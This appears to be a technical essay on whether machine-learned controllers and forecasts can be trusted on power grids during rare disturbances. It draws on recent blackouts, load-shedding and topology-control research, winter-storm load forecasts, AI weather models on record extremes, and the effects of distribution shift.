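| Iberia, 2025 | Unforeseen combination and missing mechanism | Overvoltage relays | Thresholds too low or without a delay |
| Eastern US, April 2026 | Probably missing mechanism | Solar plant controls | Unstable on a weakened network |
| Northern Virginia, July 2026 | Outsized disturbance | Data centre backup systems | Transfer after brief voltage disturbances |

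The settings usually made sense to the owners, who were each protecting one site. A turbine that rides through too many dips may damage its gearbox, and a data centre that stays connected during a disturbance puts its servers at risk. The danger came from many sites reacting to the same signal within seconds, which no single owner could see.

A learned controller has to act in an environment that includes these settings. A training simulator built from the grid code would have kept Spanish generators connected up to 435 kV and South Australian turbines running through a seventh dip. A controller could score perfectly in that simulator and still be unprepared for the real event. This does not establish whether learned control would have done better than the existing equipment in any of these cases.

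Smaller disturbances can reveal some of these settings in advance. Virginia's data centres had disconnected from the grid twice before, and Spanish plants had a history of tripping on high voltage. ENTSO-E's panel therefore recommends that operators investigate every unexpected generator trip, including those that cause no harm. These investigations would also produce better data for training and testing.

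Simulations of rare disturbances depend on records of what happened. pv magazine reports that several plant owners told the expert panel investigating the Iberian blackout that they had no fault records, and that local network companies had no production data for generators below 1 MW. Two inverter manufacturers volunteered aggregate figures for rooftop solar. After a year of investigation by 49 experts, the causes of some disconnections are still unknown, so nobody can simulate them yet.

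## What learned controllers are asked to do, and the argument for using them

A learned controller is a controller whose rule from measurements to actions came out of machine learning, usually as a neural network. As a formula, it computes

u = π(y; θ)

where y is the set of measurements, u is the action, and θ is the set of coefficients that training has adjusted. Much of what people call AI on the grid falls outside this definition, because a person makes the final decision or because machine learning supplied only a forecast.

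In adaptive control, an older method, an engineer chooses a rule with a few adjustable numbers, and an algorithm keeps updating those numbers during operation. For example, a battery controller might estimate the grid's inertia and respond more strongly when inertia is low. A neural network's coefficients, by contrast, normally stay fixed once it enters service.

At each step, an optimiser uses a model of the grid to run a new search for the action with the best predicted outcome. This search takes time while the event is under way. A learned controller does most of its calculation beforehand, in training, and then needs only milliseconds to choose an action.

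A learned adviser can contain the same neural network as a learned controller, but an operator sees its output and decides what to do. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, presented an emergency control algorithm as decision support for operators (PNNL, 2019) and a later platform as a way to automate responses within seconds of a disturbance (PNNL, 2021).

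The table orders the main proposals by speed. The fastest ones need full authority to act, because nobody could approve their actions in time.

| Task | Time to act | Typical inputs | Actions | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverter control | Milliseconds to seconds | Local frequency, voltage and current | Active and reactive power | Small deviations, little control effort |
| Emergency load shedding | Seconds | Voltages and load at many substations | Share of load to disconnect at each | Fast recovery, little load lost |
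| Switching and redispatch | Minutes | Line flows, generation, load, network layout | Switching lines, moving generation | No overloads, low cost |
| Control-room assistance | Minutes or longer | Alarms, documents, operators' questions | Text, displays, suggestions | Correct prediction of missing text or data |

### Frequency and voltage control in inverters

An inverter controller reads local measurements many times a second and sets the power that the inverter delivers. For frequency control, a typical training objective is to minimise the total over time of

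a × (frequency deviation)² + b × (control power)²

The weights a and b set the trade-off between reducing the deviation and using less battery power. In reinforcement learning, the reward is the negative of this quantity. In imitation learning, the network learns to copy another controller, such as an optimiser that is too slow to run inside the inverter.

Researchers are still studying both neural networks and hybrids for this task. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) applies imitation learning to small grids that can run on their own, and constrains the training to keep the grid stable. *Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (2026) combines learning with data-enabled predictive control, which predicts the grid's behaviour from recorded data and chooses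 each action by optimisation.

The second study simulates 165 scenarios on a grid with nine buses (points where lines, generators or loads connect): 108 short circuits, 30 lines that trip and reclose, 15 permanent line outages, six sudden changes in load and six quiet runs. A random split leaves 42 scenarios for testing, including only one permanent outage. The researchers also kept the loss of one particular line out of training, calibration and ordinary testing. They tested it separately and treat that test as outside the guarantee. This single trip is the closest the design comes to an unfamiliar event. The other test scenarios come from the same mix as the training scenarios, so good results on them would provide little evidence about performance under rare disturbances.

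### Emergency load shedding

After a short circuit, air-conditioner motors can stall and draw so much current that voltage stays low for many seconds. The usual defence is undervoltage relays, which disconnect customers in steps wherever voltage remains below a fixed threshold. Since 2019, PNNL researchers have been trying to replace or supplement these relays with a policy that uses measurements from many substations together.

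Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a method called deep Q-learning. A neural network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a when the grid is in condition s. The reward counts both the cost of the action, such as disconnected load, and any breach of operating limits. The controller tries an action in the simulator and receives a reward r, and the grid moves to a new condition s′. Training then shifts the estimate Q(s, a) towards

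r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over all the actions a′ available next. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. Early in training, the controller mostly acts at random to explore. Once deployed, it picks the action with the highest estimate.

The team tested load shedding on a standard 39-bus grid and dynamic braking on a smaller grid with four generators. In dynamic braking, a resistor briefly absorbs energy from generators that are speeding up. The team compared its method with older Q-learning and an optimiser, and reported that the method worked well despite noisy measurements and inaccurate model parameters.

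On larger grids, a controller has far more possible actions. In *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the controller runs on a 300-bus grid and decides every 0.1 seconds what share of the load to disconnect, from 0 to 20%, at each of 34 buses. Even with only two options per bus, there would be about 17 billion combinations at every step. No optimiser could try them all in 0.1 seconds, though a good one would not need to try every combination.

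The best published result comes from *Towards Intelligent Emergency Control for Large-scale Power Systems* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which ran 56,000 scenarios on a synthetic model of the Texas grid with more than 3,000 buses. The learned control disconnected 26% less load on average than the comparison and outperformed existing rule-based control in 99.7% of scenarios. In the other 0.3%, about 168 scenarios, it might have disconnected slightly more load than the rule-based control, or it might have allowed a grid collapse that the rule-based control would have prevented. The headline figures do not distinguish between these outcomes, although the difference matters more for assurance than the average does.

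PNNL also tested its method on models and data from PacifiCorp, a utility in the western United States. The project's final report, *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023), gives a response time about 20% better than current industrial practice. The team built a hybrid controller that switches between learned and rule-based control depending on conditions. The funding agency's targets called for the team's tests on a 2,000-bus grid to include at least ten extreme faults that were not used in training. The project ended in November 2022 with public software and a link to a commercial tool for operators. The final report lists no follow-on funding and describes no live operation.

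Researchers recognised throughout that safety was a problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency LoadShedding of Power Systems* (2020), from the same laboratory, acknowledges that most reinforcement learning methods usually cannot guarantee a system's safety. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control*, Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) tried adding explicit safety constraints to training on the 39-bus grid.

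### Network switching and redispatch

When a line is close to overheating, an operator can order some generators to produce more and others less, which is called redispatch and costs money. The operator can also change the paths that power takes, either by disconnecting a line or by splitting a substation so that its lines no longer all meet. This is called switching and is nearly free, but a large network has too many possible layouts for anyone to compare them all.

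In 2019 the French grid operator RTE launched Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions to test whether reinforcement learning could help run a grid. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes the rules and results. Each competing program, or agent, acts once every five simulated minutes. Lines that stay overloaded for too long disconnect automatically, and the run ends as soon as any load or generator loses its connection. The first grid had 14 substations. The 2020 competitions used one with 36 substations and about 65,000 switching actions, then one with 118 substations. Starting in 2020, an opponent also attacked lines.

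Agents with a trained component won every round from 2019 to 2023, but few relied on it alone. One of the two winners in 2019 chose actions without first trying them in the simulator, and according to the survey it is the only agent known to have done so. Later winners typically used a neural network to propose a shortlist of actions, simulated each one and took the best. They also used hand-written rules, such as doing nothing while line loadings are low and reconnecting any disconnected line.

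Programs without learning came close to winning. In 2022 Alibaba's team took second place with a brute-force search, after finding that reinforcement learning did no better. The third-placed team, from the Honda Research Institute, picked 1,000 line-switching actions at random, combined them with redispatch, and used whichever combination most reduced the worst overload.

The Austrian company enliteAI won that year with an agent that combined redispatch and a network trained by a version of AlphaZero, the method behind DeepMind's chess and Go programs. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) reports that the agent had a survival rate of 82% on the 118-substation grid, compared with 75% for redispatch alone, and that its redispatch costs were 60% lower.

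They then used the agent to plan a day ahead, on about 245 simulated days with congestion. Redispatch alone left 0.68% of the original overload, and switching alone left 5.2%. A balanced mix of the two left 0.39% and needed a fifth as much redispatch as redispatch alone. To test the effect of forecast errors, they changed wind output by 10% everywhere, or by 25% in opposite directions in the east and west. More than three quarters of the switching actions still reduced congestion, but a small share made it much worse than doing nothing, with overloads the researchers call potentially disastrous.

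More recent work suggests that the benefit of learning depends on the method. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) compares a new agent with a standard learned agent and with a greedy search, which simulates the candidate actions and takes the one with the best immediate result. On the 14-substation grid, the new agent and the greedy search both kept the grid running for an average of 2,017 steps, or about a week at five minutes a step, while the standard agent averaged 1,679. The new agent decided about six times as fast as the search, but the search took only 0.19 milliseconds per decision, and 184 milliseconds on the 36-substation grid. Both times are a tiny part of five minutes, so speed would become an advantage only on much larger grids or with plans that look many steps ahead.

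These competitions provide no evidence about frequency or voltage stability, because the simulator itself balances generation and load and controls voltage. The agent's task is to keep lines from overloading.

### Language-model assistants

A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, can answer questions in ordinary language. In *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) propose eGridGPT, an assistant for US control rooms. It would help operators interpret alarms, build displays in answer to their questions and work with a digital twin, a simulation that follows the live grid. Its training objective, predicting missing parts of text or data, is only indirectly related to keeping a grid stable.

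The proposal presents a design but no benchmark results. Its developers warn that such models can produce plausible but false statements, and they call for rigorous testing and human oversight. Such an assistant is a learned adviser, and would become a controller only if someone connected its suggestions directly to equipment. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is now funding AI tools to support grid operators in real time.

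### What is in use in late 2026

The best-documented control-room tool is GridOptions, at the Dutch grid operator TenneT. It analyses and recommends ways to relieve congestion, and a human operator decides. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis based partly on observation in the control room, describes the tool's communication with operators as one-way. The thesis calls GridOptions an AI-powered "strategy optimisation tool", so GridOptions may search for options each time instead of applying a trained policy.

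AI4REALNET, a European research project that runs until March 2027 and includes RTE and TenneT as partners, is developing assistants that contain trained policies. Its open-source software recommends switching and redispatch to operators and estimates how certain each recommendation is. The LF Energy foundation hosts the software and lists it at the "sandbox" stage. In *AINETUS*, a presentation to the foundation, the project's coordinator, Bessa, said that people remain accountable, and planned to integrate the components on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026. One component is meant to predict when the agent will fail, which is a form of the monitoring that an assurance argument needs.

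An installation in China is the most likely case of a learned controller on a real transmission grid. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented Grid Mind, a voltage control agent that they tested in tens of thousands of scenarios on a 14-bus grid. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* reports that developers later installed a software prototype in the control centre of Jiangsu Electric Power Company, part of the State Grid Corporation of China. The prototype exchanges data with the company's energy management system every five minutes and is meant to regulate voltage and reduce transmission losses without overloading lines.

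The developers report a real installation, but their summary doesn't specify whether the agent's commands go directly to equipment or to an operator. Their evidence consists of numerical studies on snapshots of the actual grid. The summary dates from 2020, so it isn't evidence that the prototype is still running. The agent computes an answer in under 20 milliseconds but receives new data only every five minutes, so the last 84 seconds before Spain's grid separated from France's could have passed between updates.

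Elsewhere, utilities mostly use machine learning for tasks other than control. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, lists demand forecasting and prioritizing maintenance. An expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to retrace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons. Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*, reports that the Texas grid operator ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for planning new grid connections. Even these uses have drawn scrutiny. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* includes a report that a New York audit found a risk in utilities' growing dependence on AI.

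None of these is a confirmed case of a learned controller acting on a transmission grid without human approval. Operators have reasons for caution. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) reports that control-room staff expect a new tool to be accurate and available at all hours, and expect to be able to take manual control if it malfunctions. A switching tool that acts every five minutes can meet the last condition, but with a controller that acts in milliseconds, staff can only limit the damage after its first mistakes.

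### The argument for learned control

Supporters of learned control argue roughly as follows:

1. Severe disturbances develop faster than people can respond.
2. Engineers choose fixed settings for a few expected conditions, and no such setting suits every mix of plant.
3. Learned policies adapt to conditions and outperform fixed settings in simulation.
4. Grid operators should therefore use them.

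Huang and colleagues support the first premise with the 2011 blackout in the US Southwest, which unfolded over 11 minutes, too little time for operators to understand the causes and act. Recent events have been faster, so the premise is sound. However, it supports automation in general, including relays, rather than learned controllers in particular.

The second premise is partly right. Huang and colleagues criticise "set-and-forget" protection and lookup tables based on a few forecast conditions. South Australia's load shedding illustrates the problem, because it was designed for half the rate of frequency change that occurred in 2016. But a fixed rule can respond differently to different events. A battery that discharges 10 MW for every 0.01 Hz fall in frequency responds more to a larger loss, with no change to its setting. Engineers can also update ordinary settings when the mix of plant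 changes.

A trained network usually has fixed coefficients too. Its developers choose the training scenarios in advance, as protection engineers choose their study cases, but they can include thousands instead of a handful. This is an advantage because the policy can respond to many measurements at once, but the policy still depends on assumptions made beforehand. The Jiangsu prototype is a partial exception because its developers describe periodic training during operation, though this means the controller in service differs somewhat from the one engineers tested.

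The strength of the third premise depends on what learned controllers are compared with. Learned load shedding has outperformed fixed relays by a wide margin. In the switching competitions, learned controllers had a much smaller advantage over a search through simulated actions, and the standard learned agent in the 2026 study did worse than the search. Learning seems most useful where it shortens a search that would otherwise take too long. Load shedding at dozens of substations is a better example of this than switching every five minutes on a 36-substation grid.

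Better results in simulation justify using a controller on a real grid only if real disturbances resemble the simulated ones. Huang and colleagues point out that catastrophes are rare in reality but easy to create in a simulator, so a policy can train on many of them. This training can cover very large disturbances and any combination that the developers include. It cannot cover a mechanism that is missing from the simulator, such as the limit on voltage dips in South Australia's wind turbines.

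Supporters can fairly reply that existing schemes also depend on simulation, and that human operators have even less practice. Cassiadoro and colleagues note that some emergency tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them in their career. A learned controller should not have to be perfect if relays and operators are not. But to show that it is safer, engineers would need to compare how each option fails as well as how often. An undervoltage relay has a threshold and a delay, which an engineer can check against a planned event. A neural network that sets load shedding at 34 buses can fail in many more ways, and a low average loss of load does not rule them out.

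### What would have helped in Iberia

The Iberian blackout supports the first premise better than any other recent event. Available reactors stayed disconnected because staff had to switch each one by hand, and the collapse came less than 90 seconds after voltages began to rise. Yet the European expert panel recommended automatic reactor switching and voltage control by renewable plants, neither of which needs machine learning.

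An automatic reactor scheme can be very simple. It connects a reactor when the local voltage has stayed above a set level for a few seconds, and disconnects it when voltage falls below a lower level. For a renewable plant, ordinary voltage control makes the reactive power that the plant absorbs depend on voltage:

Q = k × (V − V_target)

Here k is a fixed coefficient, and the plant absorbs more reactive power as voltage rises, up to its limit. Spain's fixed power factor rule tied absorption to generation instead. Replacing it with this voltage rule would have reversed the plants' response and required only one coefficient. Engineers would still have had to choose k carefully, since too strong a response can cause oscillations.

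A learned controller could have switched the reactors as quickly as the simple scheme, but it would have needed the same remote switches, measurements and authority, which Spain lacked. Once these exist, the learned controller has to outperform the simple scheme by enough to justify the extra work of showing that it is safe. In the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, which suggests that ordinary control had plenty of room for improvement.

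Machine learning might have helped more during the half hour before the collapse, when the operators' measures against oscillations pushed voltage up. Choosing actions that would damp the oscillations without raising the voltage is a harder problem, and the operators had time to consult an advisory tool. But a learned tool, like a conventional optimiser, would have needed a model that included both the faulty solar plant controls and the actual relay settings. Investigators worked out much of this only after the blackout.

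## Learned forecasts and their errors in extreme conditions

Machine learning also affects the grid indirectly, through forecasts of load, wind and solar power. Operators use these forecasts to decide, a day or more ahead, which power stations should run. Large thermal units take hours to start, so this decision largely determines how much inertia, reserve and voltage support the grid has when a disturbance comes. A bad forecast can therefore leave the grid short of these before any controller has to act.

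### From a forecast error to a thinner margin

Suppose an operator forecasts an evening load of 30 GW and 12 GW of wind. Conventional plants must supply the other 18 GW. The operator schedules 20 GW of conventional capacity, which leaves 2 GW spare in case the largest source, at 1.8 GW, trips. The evening is colder than expected, and load reaches 31.2 GW, 4% above the forecast. The plants raise their output to 19.2 GW, leaving only 0.8 GW spare.

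Frequency is still normal at this point, and there may be no alarm. But if the largest source trips now, the grid will be 1 GW short. Batteries can cover the shortfall until they run out, and then the operator has to import power or disconnect customers.

With an accurate forecast, the operator would have scheduled another 1.2 GW of plant. If each gigawatt of plant stores 5 GW·s, the grid also has 6 GW·s less inertia. On a grid with 110 GW·s, that makes the initial fall in frequency only about 5% steeper, so the loss of the plant's reserve matters much more. The unscheduled plant may also have been the only one in its region that could absorb much reactive power.

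Forecasting too much wind or too little load leaves a smaller margin than planned. The opposite errors leave a larger margin but waste money and fuel.

### Average error and tail error

Operators usually report the average size of their forecast errors over all hours, as a percentage of load. This average can hide tail error, which is the error in rare, extreme hours. Suppose one model is wrong by 1.5% in ordinary hours and by 10% in the coldest 1% of hours, for an average error of 1.59%. A second model is wrong by 1.2% in ordinary hours and by 20% in the coldest ones, for an average of 1.39%. The second model looks better by average error, although its error is twice as large when the grid is under most strain. An operator who sets reserve in proportion to average error would cut reserve by about 12% after switching to the second model.

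The form of the forecast matters too. A point forecast is a single number, and many learned models produce one by minimising squared error in training. If the outcome is Y and the forecast is c, the expected squared error is

Var(Y) + (E[Y] − c)²

which is smallest when c equals the mean, E[Y]. If tomorrow's peak load is equally likely to be 130 or 146 GW, the best point forecast by this measure is 138 GW. It will be 8 GW too low whenever the higher value occurs, even though the model has made no mistake.

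A probabilistic forecast gives the chance of each outcome. Weather centres usually produce one as an ensemble, a set of perhaps 50 simulated futures. In this example, half of these futures would lead to a load of 146 GW, so the operator could prepare for it.

### Calibration

A probabilistic forecast is calibrated if events occur as often as it predicts. For example, suppose each hour's forecast includes a load level that it gives actual load a 5% chance of exceeding. If the forecast is calibrated, load should exceed that level 5% of the time over many hours. The table shows invented results for 10,000 hours.

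| Hours | Number of hours | Hours when load exceeded the 5% level | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coldest 1% | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All others | 9,900 | 460 | 4.6% |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 5.0% |

Overall, this forecast is perfectly calibrated, but an operator who held just enough reserve to meet the 5% level would run short in 40% of the coldest hours. An overall check is insensitive to errors in those hours. Even if load exceeded the level in all 100 of them and in exactly 5% of all other hours, the overall exceedance rate would rise only to 5.95%.

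Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found a real case of this in temperature forecasts. They applied a standard statistical correction, fitted to earlier forecasts, to the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The corrected forecasts seemed well calibrated over all temperatures, but they overpredicted record-breaking heat. Their probabilities added up to 100 events for every 72 that occurred. The uncorrected ensemble underpredicted it, with 100 events predicted for every 148 that occurred.

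Even matching totals would not prove calibration, because probabilities that are too high in some cases and too low in others can cancel out (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, *Beyond the record*, 2026).

### Load forecasts in two winter storms

During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, PJM and several other US grid operators underestimated demand. The cold that raised demand also disabled power stations. Power Magazine reports 90,500 MW of generation outages and 5,400 MW of load disconnected by operators. Underestimating demand is most dangerous in such conditions, because the reserve meant to cover the shortfall is failing at the same time.

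PJM made the opposite error in Winter Storm Fern, in late January 2026. On 22 January it forecast a peak load of 147,347 MW for the morning of 27 January, which would have been a winter record. According to Monitoring Analytics (2026), PJM's independent market monitor, hourly load stayed below 140,000 MW throughout the storm. The forecast was therefore at least 7,300 MW, or 5%, too high.

Most of the load forecast error came from the weather forecast. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) shows that the effective temperature, which allows for wind, was 6°F (3.3°C) warmer than predicted. PJM had added about 2 GW to its load forecast because it expected temperatures 2°F colder than on its previous record day. At that rate of about 1 GW per °F, the 6°F difference accounts for roughly 6 GW of the error.

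Closed schools and offices also reduced demand. PJM has to publish its day-ahead load forecast by 1 p.m., but schools announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., shortly before the morning peak. Any forecasting method therefore has to work without the announcements, though it could estimate how likely closures are.

PJM also had to act on its forecast early, committing gas plants by 9 a.m. on Friday 23 January for the period until Tuesday morning. The extra plants made a shortage less likely, but fuel was scarce, and PJM was holding back about 5 GW of oil-fired units to save their oil for emergencies.

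In Texas, too, demand was lower than first forecast, which ERCOT's *Post-Event Report* (2026) attributes partly to cloud cover. Large customers also cut their consumption, by an estimated 4,200 MW or so in oil and gas operations and 4,100 MW in cryptocurrency mining (ERCOT, 2026). Without these and some smaller cuts, the Monday morning peak would have been about 9 GW higher, at 84,558 MW. A model that predicts load from temperature alone would miss such cuts.

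These accounts of Fern do not separate machine-learned load forecasts from conventional ones, so they are evidence about load forecasting in general. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists a learned tool, already in use, that forecasts the charge in batteries and the consumption of large flexible loads such as cryptocurrency mines. Comparing its output with the 4,100 MW cut would directly test a learned forecast in extreme conditions.

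PJM's forecast error during the storm was well above its usual level. *System Operations Report* (Smith and Kimmel, 2026) gives an average hourly error of 1.73% for January as a whole. Enverus, which sells a competing forecast, puts PJM's day-ahead error at 3.89% for 26 to 30 January and its own at 1.83%. If the two PJM figures are comparable, PJM's error on the other 26 days of the month averaged about 1.3%, a third of the storm figure.

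Official reviews suggest that forecasting has improved since Elliott but remains a weakness. Utility Dive reports that federal reviewers found demand forecasts for the storms of January 2025 more accurate than in the past. FERC (the federal energy regulator) and NERC reviewed the storms of early 2026. They found that the grid had performed well but listed demand forecasting among the things to improve.

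### How learned weather models handle extremes

Much of PJM's error began with temperature, so better weather forecasts would help directly. A physics-based weather model solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere, while a learned model predicts its next state from patterns in decades of past weather. The learned model can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed the strongest storms from the training data of FourCastNet, a learned weather model. They left out every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which excludes roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. For comparison, they trained other versions on the full data, and on data that kept all the strong cyclones but dropped the same number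 of samples at random. They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

All versions of the model were about equally accurate on ordinary global weather. For Hurricane Lee, which reached Category 5 in 2023, nearly all forecasts from the two versions trained on strong cyclones fell below 970 hPa, the threshold for that category. The version trained without them never forecast a pressure below 980 hPa. It predicted a moderate Category 3 storm, with no indication that the forecast was wrong. Training on squared error may have blurred all the forecasts somewhat, but it cannot explain this difference, because only the training data varied between versions.

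Versions whose training data lacked strong cyclones in just one ocean basin did better in that basin, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. An event with no precedent in one region can therefore still resemble events in the model's training data from other regions.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares how well three leading learned models and HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model, forecast real heat, cold and wind records. It defines a record as any value beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for that place and calendar month. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, though neighbouring places often counted the same event. The learned models generally had smaller errors across all weather, but HRES forecast the records better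 at almost every lead time. The learned models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken.

In October 2026, two studies of probabilistic models argued that Zhang and colleagues had compared different kinds of forecast. The learned models were trained to minimize squared error, so they predicted an average of possible futures, while HRES simulates one possible future. Even a perfect model that predicts this average will understate records, and it will understate larger records by more.

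Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from two learned ensembles and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They used the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For record heat forecast three days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 21% and 24% better than the physics-based one. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble forecast, compared with 9% to 21% for the learned ensembles.

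Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind in the same year, scoring how well each predicted the chance and size of a record. At two days ahead, the learned ensembles beat ECMWF's by 18% to 34% on heat and 34% to 41% on cold. At ten days, the gains shrank to 2% to 10% on heat and 9% to 17% on cold. For wind at two days, three of the four were 16% to 19% better and the fourth was 29% worse. The claim that learned models cannot forecast beyond past records is therefore too broad, and the results for cold are encouraging for winter load forecasts.

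Several details limit how much an operator can infer from these gains:

- For one of the learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2, about 99% of the improvement on heat records two days ahead came from cases where no record occurred. It raised fewer false alarms but predicted the actual records hardly any better.
- Rankings depend on which estimate of past weather serves as the truth. Two standard datasets contain 622,799 and 795,818 heat records for 2022, but only 317,268 are in both.
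- Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the learned ensembles still beat the physics-based one, but about half of the station records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles.
- *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that all models, learned and physics-based, lose skill markedly at the highest temperatures.

Sun and colleagues' result is compatible with the later ones. They removed strong tropical cyclones in all regions from the training data, whereas a local heat record may resemble weather from another region that is in a global model's training data.

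For cyclones, training data seems to matter a great deal. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that the best learned ensemble predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but underestimated peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on both global weather data and observations of nearly 5,000 cyclones. The model predicted wind speed better than a specialised physics-based model. Its average error in a storm's position five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble.

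### Ordinary accuracy and the remedies for bad tails

Operators can reply that most hours are ordinary and that learned forecasts reduce error in those hours. ERCOT argues that machine learning captures demand patterns that linear models miss. In Wessel and colleagues' test, WeatherNext 2's three-day temperature forecasts scored 25% better than ECMWF's over all conditions. Smaller errors in ordinary hours save fuel and leave more reserve free for equipment failures. This argument is sound as long as operators do not cut reserve in extreme weather because the average error is lower.

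One remedy for tail errors is to blend models. If two unbiased forecasts have the same error variance σ² and their errors have correlation ρ, the error variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging two equally accurate forecasts cuts the typical error by 23% if their errors have a correlation of 0.2, but by less than 3% if the correlation is 0.9. Zhang and colleagues found that learned models tend to make mistakes on the same events, so combining a learned model with a physics-based one should help more than combining two learned ones. Alet and colleagues report that adding their model to a weighted average of existing cyclone forecasts substantially improved the average. But blending several load models would have helped PJM little during Fern if all of them had used the same temperature forecast.

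An operator can also hold extra reserve when models disagree. If three models predict peaks of 138, 141 and 147 GW, the operator might prepare for the highest instead of the average of 142 GW. This doesn't protect against an error that all three models share. Wessel and colleagues found that at short lead times the spread of ECMWF's ensemble was only 65% to 70% of what it should have been given its actual errors. Reserves based on the raw spread would therefore be too small even in ordinary weather.

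The last remedy is for people to override the forecast. Walter, Cabezas and colleagues at PJM argue in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that operators need human judgement when a situation is new to the model. Their example is spring 2020, when pandemic restrictions reduced PJM's weekday peak load by an average of 10.4% and models trained on earlier years no longer matched how people used electricity. They add that it can be hard to tell when a model has deteriorated enough to justify retraining it or switching to a backup.

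Meteorologists and operators have hours or days to question a forecast, but they must decide before the deadline for committing power plants. To overrule the forecast for Tuesday on the Friday morning before Winter Storm Fern, PJM's staff would have had to bet that the cold would be milder than predicted. If they had been wrong, they would have been short of generating capacity during the storm.

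## Why learned controllers fail outside their training conditions

Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and in use, can do more harm in a learned controller than in a forecast. The controller responds to unfamiliar conditions within milliseconds or minutes, while meteorologists have hours to correct a forecast they doubt. The controller's actions also affect which conditions come next.

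### Forms of distribution shift

Some shifts change only which readings the controller receives. If load rises above its previous record, the right action for any given set of readings stays the same, but the training data included few readings like the new ones. Other shifts change the right action for a given set of readings, so the response the controller learned is wrong even for readings that were common in training.

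*Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model* (Arowolo, Yang and Cremer, 2026) studies classifiers that predict, from voltages and power flows before a short circuit, whether the grid would stay stable after it. If the short circuit happens at a new location, the same readings can have the opposite correct answer. The paper calls this change in the correct answer "concept shift". Data about the old location cannot determine the new answer without further examples or assumptions about causes.

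| Form of shift | Example | Do readings show it before a disturbance? |
|---|---|---|
| New values of familiar inputs | Load above any past record | Yes |
| Changed network layout | Two lines out for repair | Only if the inputs include line status or nearby flows |
| Changed dynamics | Less inertia, new inverter software | Often not |
| Corrupted measurements | False frequency readings, as in the Blue Cut fire | No, if the disturbance itself causes them |
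| Mechanism missing from the simulator | Undisclosed limit on voltage dips | No |

Random measurement errors seem manageable. The review *Graph Machine Learning* (2026) cites a graph network (a neural network whose structure matches the grid's connections) that stayed accurate on a 123-bus grid despite noise and missing data. The false readings in the Blue Cut fire were a harder problem because one short circuit caused the same error in many inverters at once.

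### Why training does little for rare conditions

Reinforcement learning maximises average reward. If disturbance k makes up a share p_k of the training runs, and a policy with coefficients θ earns J_k(θ) on it, training maximises

J(θ) = p_1 × J_1(θ) + p_2 × J_2(θ) + …

A disturbance that occurs in one training run in 10,000 has a weight of 0.0001 in the average performance across runs. A policy that does one unit better in every other run therefore improves the average even if it does 9,000 units worse in that disturbance. A disturbance absent from training does not affect the average.

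Arowolo and colleagues observed this effect on a 68-bus test grid. For one of their 22 short circuits, 1% of operating conditions led to instability, so a classifier could be right 99% of the time by always predicting stability. A classifier that minimised squared error over all cases caught 3.1% of the unstable conditions. A newer model, pretrained on 100 million synthetic datasets, caught 58.9%.

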